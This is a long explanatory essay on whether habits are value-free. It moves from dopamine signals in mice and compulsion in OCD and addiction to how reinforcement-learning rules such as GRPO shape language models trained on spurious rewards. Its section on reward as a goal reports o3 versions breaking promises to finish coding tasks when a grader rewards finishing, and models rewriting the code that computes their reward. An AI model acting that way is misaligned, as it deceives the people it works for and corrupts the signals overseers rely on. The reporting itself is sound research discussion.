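In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw points out that the results lack a dip in dopamine in the tail of the striatum when an animal withholds an expected action. Collingwood's model predicts this dip, and dopamine neurons that signal reward prediction errors show a similar one when an expected reward fails to arrive. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who co-led the mouse study, replies that holding back often involves tensing muscles, which might itself produce a positive signal.

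Whether the signal can dip affects how habits would fade. Greenstreet and colleagues saw no dips at the time of action and left negative errors out of their model of the recordings, so in that model performing a new action doesn't weaken the old habit. After 50 left turns followed by seven right turns, with α = 0.1, the strengths would be 0.995 for left and 0.52 for right. Under the 2019 update, the right turn would already be the stronger habit. Bogacz's circuit can weaken the old habit without a dip, because a rise in dopamine weakens the links to other actions.

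Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as air puffs and loud noises, and other researchers have proposed that it encodes a threat prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to threat in the same mice that showed the movement signal, and they suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, offer a single explanation for both. Their simulated learner pays a penalty when its policy π differs from a default policy π₀, which slowly follows its past behaviour:

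penalty = τ Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

Suppose τ is 1 and a mouse turns left 90 per cent of the time after a certain sound. The penalty is 0.37 if the mouse's default is still 50 per cent, and falls to 0.04 once the default reaches 80 per cent. If neurons in the tail respond to bad surprises, both threats and departures from the default would activate them, and the response to departures would fade with practice. Mahajan and Seymour stress that the resulting habits are not entirely value-free, because the penalty is part of the value being learned. They develop the argument about the tail in a July 2026 preprint, *Entropy regularised reinforcement learning reconciles aversive and action prediction errors*.

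Mistakes by well-trained mice could help distinguish these accounts. The penalty is a sum over all actions, so it is the same whichever way the mouse turns, but an action prediction error should be much larger when the mouse makes an unusual turn.

Prediction errors that don't involve reward may also be common outside the tail of the striatum. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, presented rats with pairs of neutral cues and no reward. In both the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine responses to the second cue in each pair, which the first predicted, became smaller. In a separate group of rats, the response in the nucleus accumbens returned when the researchers reversed the order of the cues. This makes a value-free teaching signal more plausible,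 but it blurs the division between regions that learn from reward and regions that learn from repetition.

The link to habits remains indirect because the lesion evidence concerns the dorsolateral striatum, whereas the best evidence for an action prediction error comes from the tail of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues found reward responses in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail. They also cite work in which dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum accompanied spontaneous movements and varied with how predictable each movement was, so the region may receive both kinds of signal.

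The tail seems able to store lasting associations. Greenstreet and colleagues cite research on monkeys in which associations that depend on the equivalent region lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. That would be long enough for a driver to turn towards an old address months after moving.

But the mice always wanted the water they were working for, and nobody devalued it to see whether they would continue. Their reliance on the tail shows that they had learned the task well, but they may still have cared about the outcome. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), Stephenson-Jones says the team thinks the signal is a mechanism responsible for habits. According to the same announcement, the team is now testing whether habits need it.

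## Is compulsion a habit that has run out of control?

If the brain strengthens an action whenever a person performs it, people could keep repeating actions that harm them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts and repeat rituals such as washing or checking. Some keep washing their hands after the skin is raw. People with addictions keep taking a drug although they know it is harming them. Trevor Robbins, Barry Everitt, Claire Gillan and others have argued that habits drive much of this behaviour.

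### Rituals and drugs as habits

Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, suggest that the urge to perform a ritual may come before the fear that seems to explain it. Someone who keeps feeling an urge to wash may conclude that they must be afraid of germs. Clinicians have often explained rituals the other way round, as purposeful acts, so that a patient fears contamination and washes to prevent it. But patients mostly understand that another wash isn't worthwhile and still cannot stop themselves.

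*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) summarises and then criticises Everitt and Robbins's three-stage account of addiction. In the first stage, people take a drug because they want its effects. In the second, the drug's reward strengthens the link between cues and drug seeking until the cues alone can trigger drug seeking. This habit can still weaken if the drug disappoints. In the third stage, compulsion, even bad experiences with the drug no longer change the link.

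The last stage resembles a value-free habit, because outcomes have stopped affecting what the person learns. But the link formed through reward in the earlier stages, so the habit as a whole is not value-free.

### Strong habits or weak goals?

A person might fail to stop because the habit is too strong or because goal-directed control is too weak. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* describes both as versions of the habit theory of OCD. A devaluation test cannot tell them apart, as Gillan and colleagues acknowledged in their study of model-based learning. To see why, suppose that

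drive to respond = G × value advantage + 4 × habit strength

where G is the weight on goals. The value advantage is 0.8 while the person wants the outcome and −0.8 after devaluation. As in the example with the rats, the chance of responding is 1/(1 + exp(−drive)).

| Person | G | Habit strength | Responds for a wanted outcome | Responds for a devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 5 | 0.5 | nearly 100% | 12% |
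| Stronger habit | 5 | 1 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Weaker goals | 2.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 50% |

The last two people are almost impossible to tell apart, but they would differ on an action they had never practised. If it led to something they wanted, the person with the stronger habit would take it 98 per cent of the time, like the comparison person, while the person with weaker goals would take it 88 per cent of the time.

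The strong-habit version also needs a mechanism that makes the habit strong. A faster learning rate would not be enough, because under the 2019 rule it also makes habits easier to lose. A compulsion that forms quickly and lasts would need a slower rate of decay, or more weight on habit in each choice.

### Devaluation tests in OCD

In the first devaluation study of OCD, which Gillan and Robbins review, people learned by trial and error which responses produced outcomes worth points. Some outcomes then lost their points, and patients were worse than healthy volunteers at withholding the responses that produced them. Patients had learned the correct responses as well as the volunteers had, but they knew less about which outcome each response produced. Those who knew less also tended to respond more for devalued outcomes, which suggests weak goal-directed learning.

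In another study, people had no chance to form a habit. They chose between two wheels that showed possible winnings and their probabilities. Healthy people tend to avoid choices they might regret, which requires comparing what each option could bring. Patients avoided such choices less, although they felt regret more strongly and were just as sensitive to the options' average payoffs. So if patients have weak goal-directed control, the weakness may affect only some kinds of planning.

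People usually perform rituals to avoid something, so researchers also tested avoidance. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), 25 patients and 25 controls learned to respond to warning signals before electric shocks. The experimenters then made one of the shocks impossible. According to de Wit and colleagues, who later used the same task, both groups could stop responding after three training trials per signal. After another 30, patients made more unnecessary responses than controls. The groups did not differ in how strongly they expected a shock or in how much the signals made them sweat, so fear does not easily explain the result.

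Weak goals could also produce the effect of practice, although that effect seems to favour the strong-habit version. In the example above, before any habit has formed, a person with weak goals responds for a devalued outcome 12 per cent of the time and the comparison person 2 per cent. Once both have a habit strength of 0.5, the figures are 50 and 12 per cent. A small study could easily miss the first difference and detect the second.

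*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* repeated the shock task in a brain scanner with 37 patients and 33 controls. Again, patients responded more than controls to the signal for a shock that could no longer come. The researchers counted even one such response as a habit, and 15 patients met this criterion. These 15 had more activity than the other patients in the caudate, a part of the striatum associated with goal-directed control. During training, activity in the putamen, which is associated with habit formation, did not differ between those who later showed habits and those who did not. The researchers therefore favour the weak-goals version. However, extra activity in the caudate need not mean that the caudate is working badly. Patients with a stronger urge to respond also had more activity there, and they may have been trying harder to resist.

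Contingency degradation gives similar results. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, found that patients' behaviour did not match their knowledge. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* explains that patients had trouble adjusting their behaviour although they reported that their actions now made less difference. Patients may fail to use what they know, or a habit may outweigh it.

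### Compulsivity in the general population

The strongest evidence for weak goal-directed control comes from the two-step task. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) gave the task and questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms to 548 people online, and then to another 1,413. In the first sample, each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms was associated with 14 per cent less model-based learning.

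In the second sample, the researchers grouped 209 questionnaire items by how people's answers varied together. One group combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts and drew on questions about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this group of items showed 17 per cent less model-based learning. Scores for anxious depression and social withdrawal showed no such link when tested separately. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* found a similar pattern in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Their self-reported compulsivity predicted poor planning better than their diagnosis did.

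Model-free learning was unrelated to any of the symptoms. This is weak evidence against strong habits, because Gillan's earlier work found that the model-free score does not predict who ignores devaluation. Gillan and colleagues say the field still needs a measure of how readily each person forms stimulus-response habits.

The planning score may also reflect how well people understood the task or how much they cared about it. Participants had to pass a short quiz, and the analysis controlled for IQ, but people who said they disliked puzzles or complex problems also planned less. Older people planned less than younger people but reported fewer symptoms of every kind, so poor planning does not by itself make people compulsive.

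*Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that weak goal-directed control and habit are compatible explanations, because weak control may lead people to rely more on habit. This is consistent with the worked example, in which weak goals do much more damage when there is a habit to override.

### A month of practice

*Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) tested habit formation more directly. For 30 days, 32 patients and 33 healthy volunteers practised two sequences of finger presses on their phones. Each sequence had six moves, some of which used two or three fingers at once. Participants had to perform each sequence correctly at least 40 times a day, or 1,200 times over the month. Patients chose to practise somewhat more than volunteers,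 completing a median of 130 sessions compared with 122.

The researchers measured automaticity by how much the timing of the presses varied from one attempt to the next. Patients became automatic more slowly than volunteers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. For one sequence, the variation fell about 63 per cent of the way to its final level in 198 attempts for the typical patient and 142 for the typical volunteer. For the other, it took 191 and 161 attempts. By the end the groups were about equal, with typical variation of around 300 milliseconds for patients and 290 for volunteers. These results are evidence against the idea that people with OCD automate their actions unusually quickly.

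After the month of practice, patients and volunteers chose between their preferred practised sequence of six presses and other sequences. In one test, they earned nothing for either choice. Both groups chose the practised sequence about as often as six presses of their own choice, and both preferred any three presses to the practised six. In another test, they earned money, and both groups switched to alternatives that paid more. The groups differed only when the practised sequence and any three presses paid equally well on average, in which case patients chose the longer, practised sequence more often than volunteers did (p = 0.04).

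Banca and colleagues suggest that the familiar sequence had become valuable in itself, perhaps because performing it relieved anxiety. If so, patients chose it for a reward the experimenters did not control, and the preference is not value-free. Alternatively, the payoffs in this test may have been harder to compare, and patients reported much more difficulty with uncertainty. The p-value is also weak evidence because the researchers compared the groups in several conditions.

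However, the experiment is a poor test of repetition's effect on choice, because people had practised pressing keys in a certain order but not choosing that sequence over an easier one. A habit of making the finger movements could make a sequence fluent once it had begun without making anyone more likely to begin it. The researchers also did not devalue the outcome, so they could not establish whether the sequences were habits in that sense.

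### Drug seeking in rats

Hogarth describes four studies in which rats learned one action for a drug and another for food, in separate sessions. After devaluation, they worked less for the food but not for the drug. In three other studies, rats that worked for a drug responded to its devaluation early in training but not after long training, much like Adams's rats that pressed for food.

Repetition can explain the effect of long training, but it can explain the difference between drug and food only if the rats had practised the drug action more. It is even harder for repetition to explain studies in which the animals did not have to work for the drug. LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013), in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, found that repeated doses of cocaine made rats more habitual. Hogarth counts 11 studies in which animals had long exposure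 to a drug before learning to work for food. In eight of them, the animals became insensitive to the food's devaluation. These animals had not practised the food action more than others, so the drug must have changed how they learned or weakened their goal-directed control.

These effects tend to disappear when rats have a choice. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* trained rats on two actions with different outcomes, and those that had received cocaine responded normally to devaluation. But choice does not always prevent habits. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats still preferred saccharin to cocaine after the saccharin had lost its value.

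Habit theorists give more weight to evidence from punishment. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes experiments in which about a fifth of rats kept working for cocaine despite electric shocks if they had been taking it for 100 days, but not if they had been taking it for 40. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* classed 18 per cent of its rats as highly compulsive. Practice may therefore be necessary for compulsion, but it is not enough, since most rats with similar training stop when shocked.

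A rat can also keep seeking a drug despite punishment without having a habit. Suppose every rat assigns the risk of shock a value of −2. A rat that values cocaine at 3 should carry on, and one that values it at 1 should stop, even if both are entirely goal-directed. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both resistance to shock and how much animals valued the drug, for example by how hard they would work for it. In 11 of them, the animals that resisted punishment also valued the drug more. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats sought cocaine less when the experimenters punished the later step of taking it, which suggests that their seeking was goal-directed. A long history of taking cocaine made seeking harder to suppress only when the rats had no other source of reward.

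Other evidence does connect persistence with habit. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* used satiety to devalue cocaine and found that resistance to shock was associated with habits that goal-directed control failed to override. In *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, a 2025 study, rats developed cocaine-seeking habits that depended on dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum. But every tenth press there produced a cue the rats associated with cocaine, so the rats that practised more also received more of this learned reward.

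### People with addictions

Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reproduces a 2016 report by Karen Ersche and colleagues, who tested 72 people with cocaine addiction and 53 controls. Participants learned which responses to pictures earned points, and then some of the outcomes became worthless. The cocaine group responded more than controls for the worthless outcomes and about equally for the others. In a shock task, however, the cocaine group made no more unnecessary responses than controls after one shock became impossible, even after long training.

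The cocaine group had also learned the points task less well. Poor learning and stressful life events predicted responding for worthless outcomes better than cocaine addiction did. This is hard to explain with a value-free model, because people who make more mistakes in training make the correct response less often, so they should form a weaker habit of making it. The researchers accept that either weak goals or strong habits could explain their result.

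Hogarth argues that such people may have been less engaged with the task. He counts 11 devaluation tests of drug users, including both of Ersche's. Eight found no sign that drug users, or the more dependent among them, were less sensitive to devaluation. In the other three, the people who ignored devaluation also knew less about how the task worked. He thinks addicted people take drugs because they value them highly, especially when distressed. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose tobacco less often if the researchers then put them in a good mood. Those whose mood the researchers managed to worsen chose it more often, even though they received no tobacco during the test. A habit that does not depend on expected outcomes would not explain this change.

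This is good evidence that drug choices can be goal-directed, but people in these tests chose between points on a screen. Someone who weighs tobacco against chocolate in a laboratory may still light a cigarette at home without thinking. Four of the eight negative tests also involved young adult smokers who were not in treatment.

Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argue that compulsion as animal researchers define it falls short of what clinicians see in patients. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that Heinz and colleagues exaggerate the contrast between addiction and OCD. For instance, they describe rituals as bringing relief and alcohol as bringing pleasure, but Ersche points out that some people with OCD hoard things because they enjoy it. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) maintain their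 criticism in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. By Ersche's account, neither side denies that people with addictions have habits, but they disagree about whether those habits become compulsions.

### Does repetition explain rituals better than drugs?

Rituals look like the better case for a value-free account. Checking a locked door for the tenth time achieves nothing, yet on this account each check would strengthen the habit of checking. Something else, such as fear, is still needed to start the repetition. The account must also explain why so few people develop compulsions from ordinary practice. Surgeons wash their hands many times a day for years, and most have no trouble stopping. Weak goal-directed control in people with compulsions could explain the difference, but rituals could also persist because they relieve anxiety, which is a form of reward that a value-free model leaves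 out.

Value-free models explain compulsive drug use less well. If habits depended only on repetition, taking a strongly rewarding drug would create no stronger a habit than drinking a glass of water equally often in the same situation. A drug could still create a habit indirectly, by giving people a reason to take it often. For example, someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day repeats the action of lighting one about 7,300 times a year.

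Drugs may also interfere with the learning signal. Cocaine raises dopamine levels, and if dopamine carries an action prediction error, the drug could make a familiar action register as a surprise. If it added 0.5 to the error every time, habit strength would level off at 1.5 instead of 1. In the earlier example, a person with normal goals and this habit would respond for a devalued outcome 88 per cent of the time. Such a habit would not be strictly value-free, because the outcome of the action would affect the habit's growth, though through the drug's chemistry and not through how much the person liked it. The idea is speculative, since the best evidence for action prediction errors comes from mice working for water.

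### What a training or treatment study would have to show

Researchers could have compulsive and non-compulsive people perform some actions many more times than others for the same outcome, and devalue that outcome at several stages of training. The strong-habit version predicts that the groups will respond alike at first and differ more with practice, while the weak-goals version predicts a difference from the start. Percentages can obscure this pattern, so researchers should compare the groups' log odds of responding. These equal the drive in the worked example, where weaker goals add 2 to the drive for a devalued outcome however much a person has practised. The study would also need a separate test of planning that doesn't involve practised actions.

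It would take many participants. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) describes a version of the avoidance task that people can do at home, because it uses unpleasant sounds such as screams instead of shocks. Language-model agents can't yet replace human participants. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) found that none of 43 studies had ruled out that the agent was only extrapolating from text about people.

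A treatment study would have to change repetition without changing fear or relief by the same amount. The usual therapy for OCD exposes patients to their triggers and encourages them not to perform the ritual. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* imitated this therapy in rats that had learned to avoid a shock. Afterwards, 37 per cent of rats with eight days of avoidance training still avoided persistently, compared with 75 per cent of those with 20 days. Longer treatment removed this difference. But the rats with more training were also more anxious, so their persistent avoidance could reflect either a stronger habit or a more persistent fear.

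During a month of practice with Banca's phone app, 14 of the 32 patients improved, 13 stayed the same and 5 got worse. All of them used the app, so there was no comparison group to show whether it caused the improvement, and those who practised more did not reliably improve more. A value-free model gives little reason to expect a benefit, because patients would have to do something else at the sink to weaken a habit of washing there. Banca and colleagues are running a controlled trial, which would be more informative if some patients used an app that took as long but never repeated a sequence.

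Researchers could test whether smoking is a value-free habit by giving smokers cigarettes without nicotine. A habit trained by the drug's reward should weaken as they smoke these cigarettes, while a value-free habit should stay just as strong. Smokers may also enjoy the taste and feel of smoking, so the study would need to measure how much they still liked it. Repetition would be the better explanation if cues kept triggering smoking at the same rate after the liking had gone, but triggered it less in smokers who had spent the same weeks doing something else when those cues appeared.

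## Do trained AI policies follow reward or their own past behaviour?

Engineers write the rules that train AI systems, so they can check exactly how reward affects learning, which nobody can do for a human brain. For many language models, the systems behind chatbots, these rules change the probability of whatever the model has just done, and the reward scales that change. A model's own past behaviour can therefore shape what it learns, even when the reward carries no information.

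### How reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, much as the actor does in an actor-critic model. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the learner has a preference p for each action, and the softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities. After each choice, every preference changes:

pₖ ← pₖ + αr(aₖ − πₖ)

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, πₖ is the probability of action k, and aₖ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. When r is 0, the policy does not change.

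Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5, both always earn a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.5. If the learner happens to take the first action, its preference for that action rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and its preference for the other falls by 0.25. The resulting gap of 0.5 raises the probability of repeating the first action to 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62, even though that action is no better than the second.

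The term in brackets is an action prediction error, so when every action earns a reward of 1, this learner changes just as a value-free learner would. Training a model to imitate its own unselected outputs has the same effect. Most methods avoid this by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from r. With a baseline of 1, the change in the example is zero.

Even without a baseline, the preferences don't drift towards either action on average. When the first action's probability is 62 per cent, taking it again widens the gap by 0.38 and taking the second action narrows it by 0.62, so the expected change is 0.62 × 0.38 − 0.38 × 0.62 = 0. But a single run can still come to favour one action strongly. If the learner starts by taking the first action five times in a row, that action's probability rises to 83 per cent. This happens in about 13 per cent of runs, compared with about 3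 per cent if each choice were a fair coin toss, because each first action makes the next more likely. If chance takes an action to 99 per cent, the learner tries the other about once in 100 choices, and one such try lowers the probability only to 97 per cent, so the run can stay with that action for a very long time.

### Rewarding answers at random

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer to, say, a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and calculates an advantage for each:

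advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with much worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics that initially solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

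| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by the toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin-toss result is the strangest. If most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, most of the penalised ones were right too, so that can't explain the result.

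Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run it. It did so in 65 per cent of answers before training and in over 90 per cent after training on random rewards. Answers with code were also right more often. When the researchers made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 22. So at least part of the gain from training probably came from the model writing code more often, which it already did often and well.

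That would also explain why random rewards help some models and not others. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote code in 92 per cent of its answers, but those answers were right only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for answers without code. Making it write code more often would therefore lower its accuracy. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly performed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

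### Why did random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, a feature of GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a limit, typically 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 60 per cent can gain 12 percentage points before reaching the limit, while one that starts at 1 per cent can gain only 0.2. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. With clipping switched off, some runs improved and others got worse, by chance. The original paper left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping and adds that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

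Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to the algorithm. In their tests with random rewards, two methods without clipping left performance flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. They then tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good actions, without a language model. GRPO tended to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not. This is good evidence that a reward-based algorithm can be biased towards frequent actions, at least in a very simple task.

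Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training without clipping often improved its score, and training with clipping could lower it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The training runs are better evidence against clipping as the cause than this calculation is, because random steps partly cancel out while a consistent bias adds up. After about 300 (17²) updates, a bias one-seventeenth the size of a typical random step would have moved the policy about as far as the random steps had.

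The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of them. Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On a newer test, neither model could complete any problems. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

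Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored much better without the chat format used in training, so training may have produced much of the original gain just by overcoming an unhelpful format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what a model can do with a few worked examples in its prompt.

However, memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and two saved versions of the model OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of its main training on general text, and the other shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selected material. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

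| Version that wrote the answers | Version that trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Chen and colleagues proposed that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers earn a reward by chance. That can't explain why the later version gained more from the same answers and rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using, and that random changes could bring them out.

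The averages matter more than the best runs. When the later version trained on the earlier one's answers, one run reached 80 per cent, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, and random rewards were supposed to rule out using them. The last row is more convincing, because one lucky run can't account for an average gain of 13.7 points. But a model that starts at 13.5 per cent has far more room to rise than to fall, so random changes could raise its average accuracy without favouring correct answers.

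In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose in some runs, from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent. Since the nonsense questions had no answers, training must have changed how the model generally responds to prompts with that instruction.

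*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the cause an open question. *Mirage or Method?* finds that such odd results depend on whether the model could already do the task, which fits most of the evidence above. But most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger current models.

### Learning from one's own most common answer

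Rewarding a model for repeating its most common past answer comes closer to a value-free habit than rewarding it at random. Shao and colleagues collected 64 of the model's answers to each problem before training, then rewarded later answers that matched the most common one (second row of the first table). The reward therefore depended only on how often the model had given each answer in those 64 attempts.

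Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer works if the model is usually right. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. The right answer will win a vote among 64 samples about 93 per cent of the time, and training will make it more common still. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the wrong answer will win just as often. Majority rewards consistently favour the answer that is already more frequent, whereas random rewards favour neither on average.

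A related method, test-time reinforcement learning, repeats the vote as the model changes, so an early lead can reinforce itself. Shao and colleagues found that it consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not models from other families.

Favouring frequent answers should also make a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many outputs. Chen and colleagues found that training on random rewards lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without. For a policy with two actions and no clipping, they show that entropy falls on average if each action starts with a probability between about 18 and 82 per cent, and rises on average if the policy starts more lopsided. A policy that starts at 50–50 already has the highest possible entropy, so any change lowers it.

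A passage quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that some groups of sampled answers became nearly identical. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. But less variety doesn't always mean better answers. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much improvement when it was trained on harder problems with random rewards.

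### Does reward become the goal?

A policy shaped by reward isn't necessarily trying to get reward. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of trained agents. The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* discusses this claim. In the update rule above, r determines how much each preference changes, but the policy doesn't have to represent or predict r. Training could therefore produce an agent that reliably earns reward but has a different goal, or no goal.

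*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-known example. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Repetition isn't needed to explain this habit-like behaviour. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training, so the rewards didn't favour either. Varying the coin's position in training should reduce the problem even if the agent practises just as much.

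One reply is that language models differ from such agents because they have read about rewards and graders before this kind of training begins. If a model reasons about what its grader rewards and scores highly as a result, training will make that reasoning more likely too. Højmark and colleagues add that working out what the grader rewards helps in many tasks, so more training should make a model more likely to discover this strategy.

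The researchers tested this on saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

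| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Past behaviour can't explain the difference between the two late copies, because they had the same history until they read the documents. The experiment works much like outcome devaluation, and by that standard the late version was very goal-directed. Further training had made it more goal-directed, the opposite of its effect on Adams's rats.

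The method doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between valuing approval for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Either motive would produce these results. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model reasons about how to "maximize final reward", but it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* warns that such reasoning can become so convoluted that it can be interpreted in almost any way.

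Models have occasionally pursued the reward itself. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards went on, rarely but measurably, to rewrite a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. So Turner's argument still holds for what the training rule requires, but it isn't a reliable prediction of what language models will learn to pursue.

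### How far does the comparison with habits go?

The parallel between the random-reward studies and habit comes from comparing their update rules with those of value-free models; the researchers were not testing theories of habit. Moskovitz and colleagues themselves describe their agent's default policy as encoding habits. They also tested the agent on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. The agent had more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours. Its default policy learned to read the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction, and the full policy had to override it when the word and ink colour differed.

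Most language models have no such separate learner. GRPO can include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is often a fixed copy of the model from before training. Such a penalty preserves old behaviour without strengthening whatever the model repeats, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Reward and past behaviour both affect the same weights, the numbers that determine what the model does.

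The clearest similarity with habits is that a policy produces its own training data. An action that becomes more likely early in training appears more often in later samples, which gives training more chances to strengthen it. But this also happens in learners that cache values, so it isn't evidence of a value-free mechanism.

A larger difference appears after training. The post on two notions of a goal points out that a trained agent only selects actions, whereas people go on learning as they act. A model with fixed weights can give the same answer a million times without becoming any more likely to give it again. Within one conversation, however, its earlier answers remain in its input and could influence the next one. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B feedback as messages in its prompt and found that, under spurious rewards, the model tended to reach the same conclusion again even when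 asked to revise its reasoning. This could be perseveration, but the same reasoning may instead have led the model to the same conclusion regardless of its earlier answer.

### Could a language model stand in for a person with compulsions?

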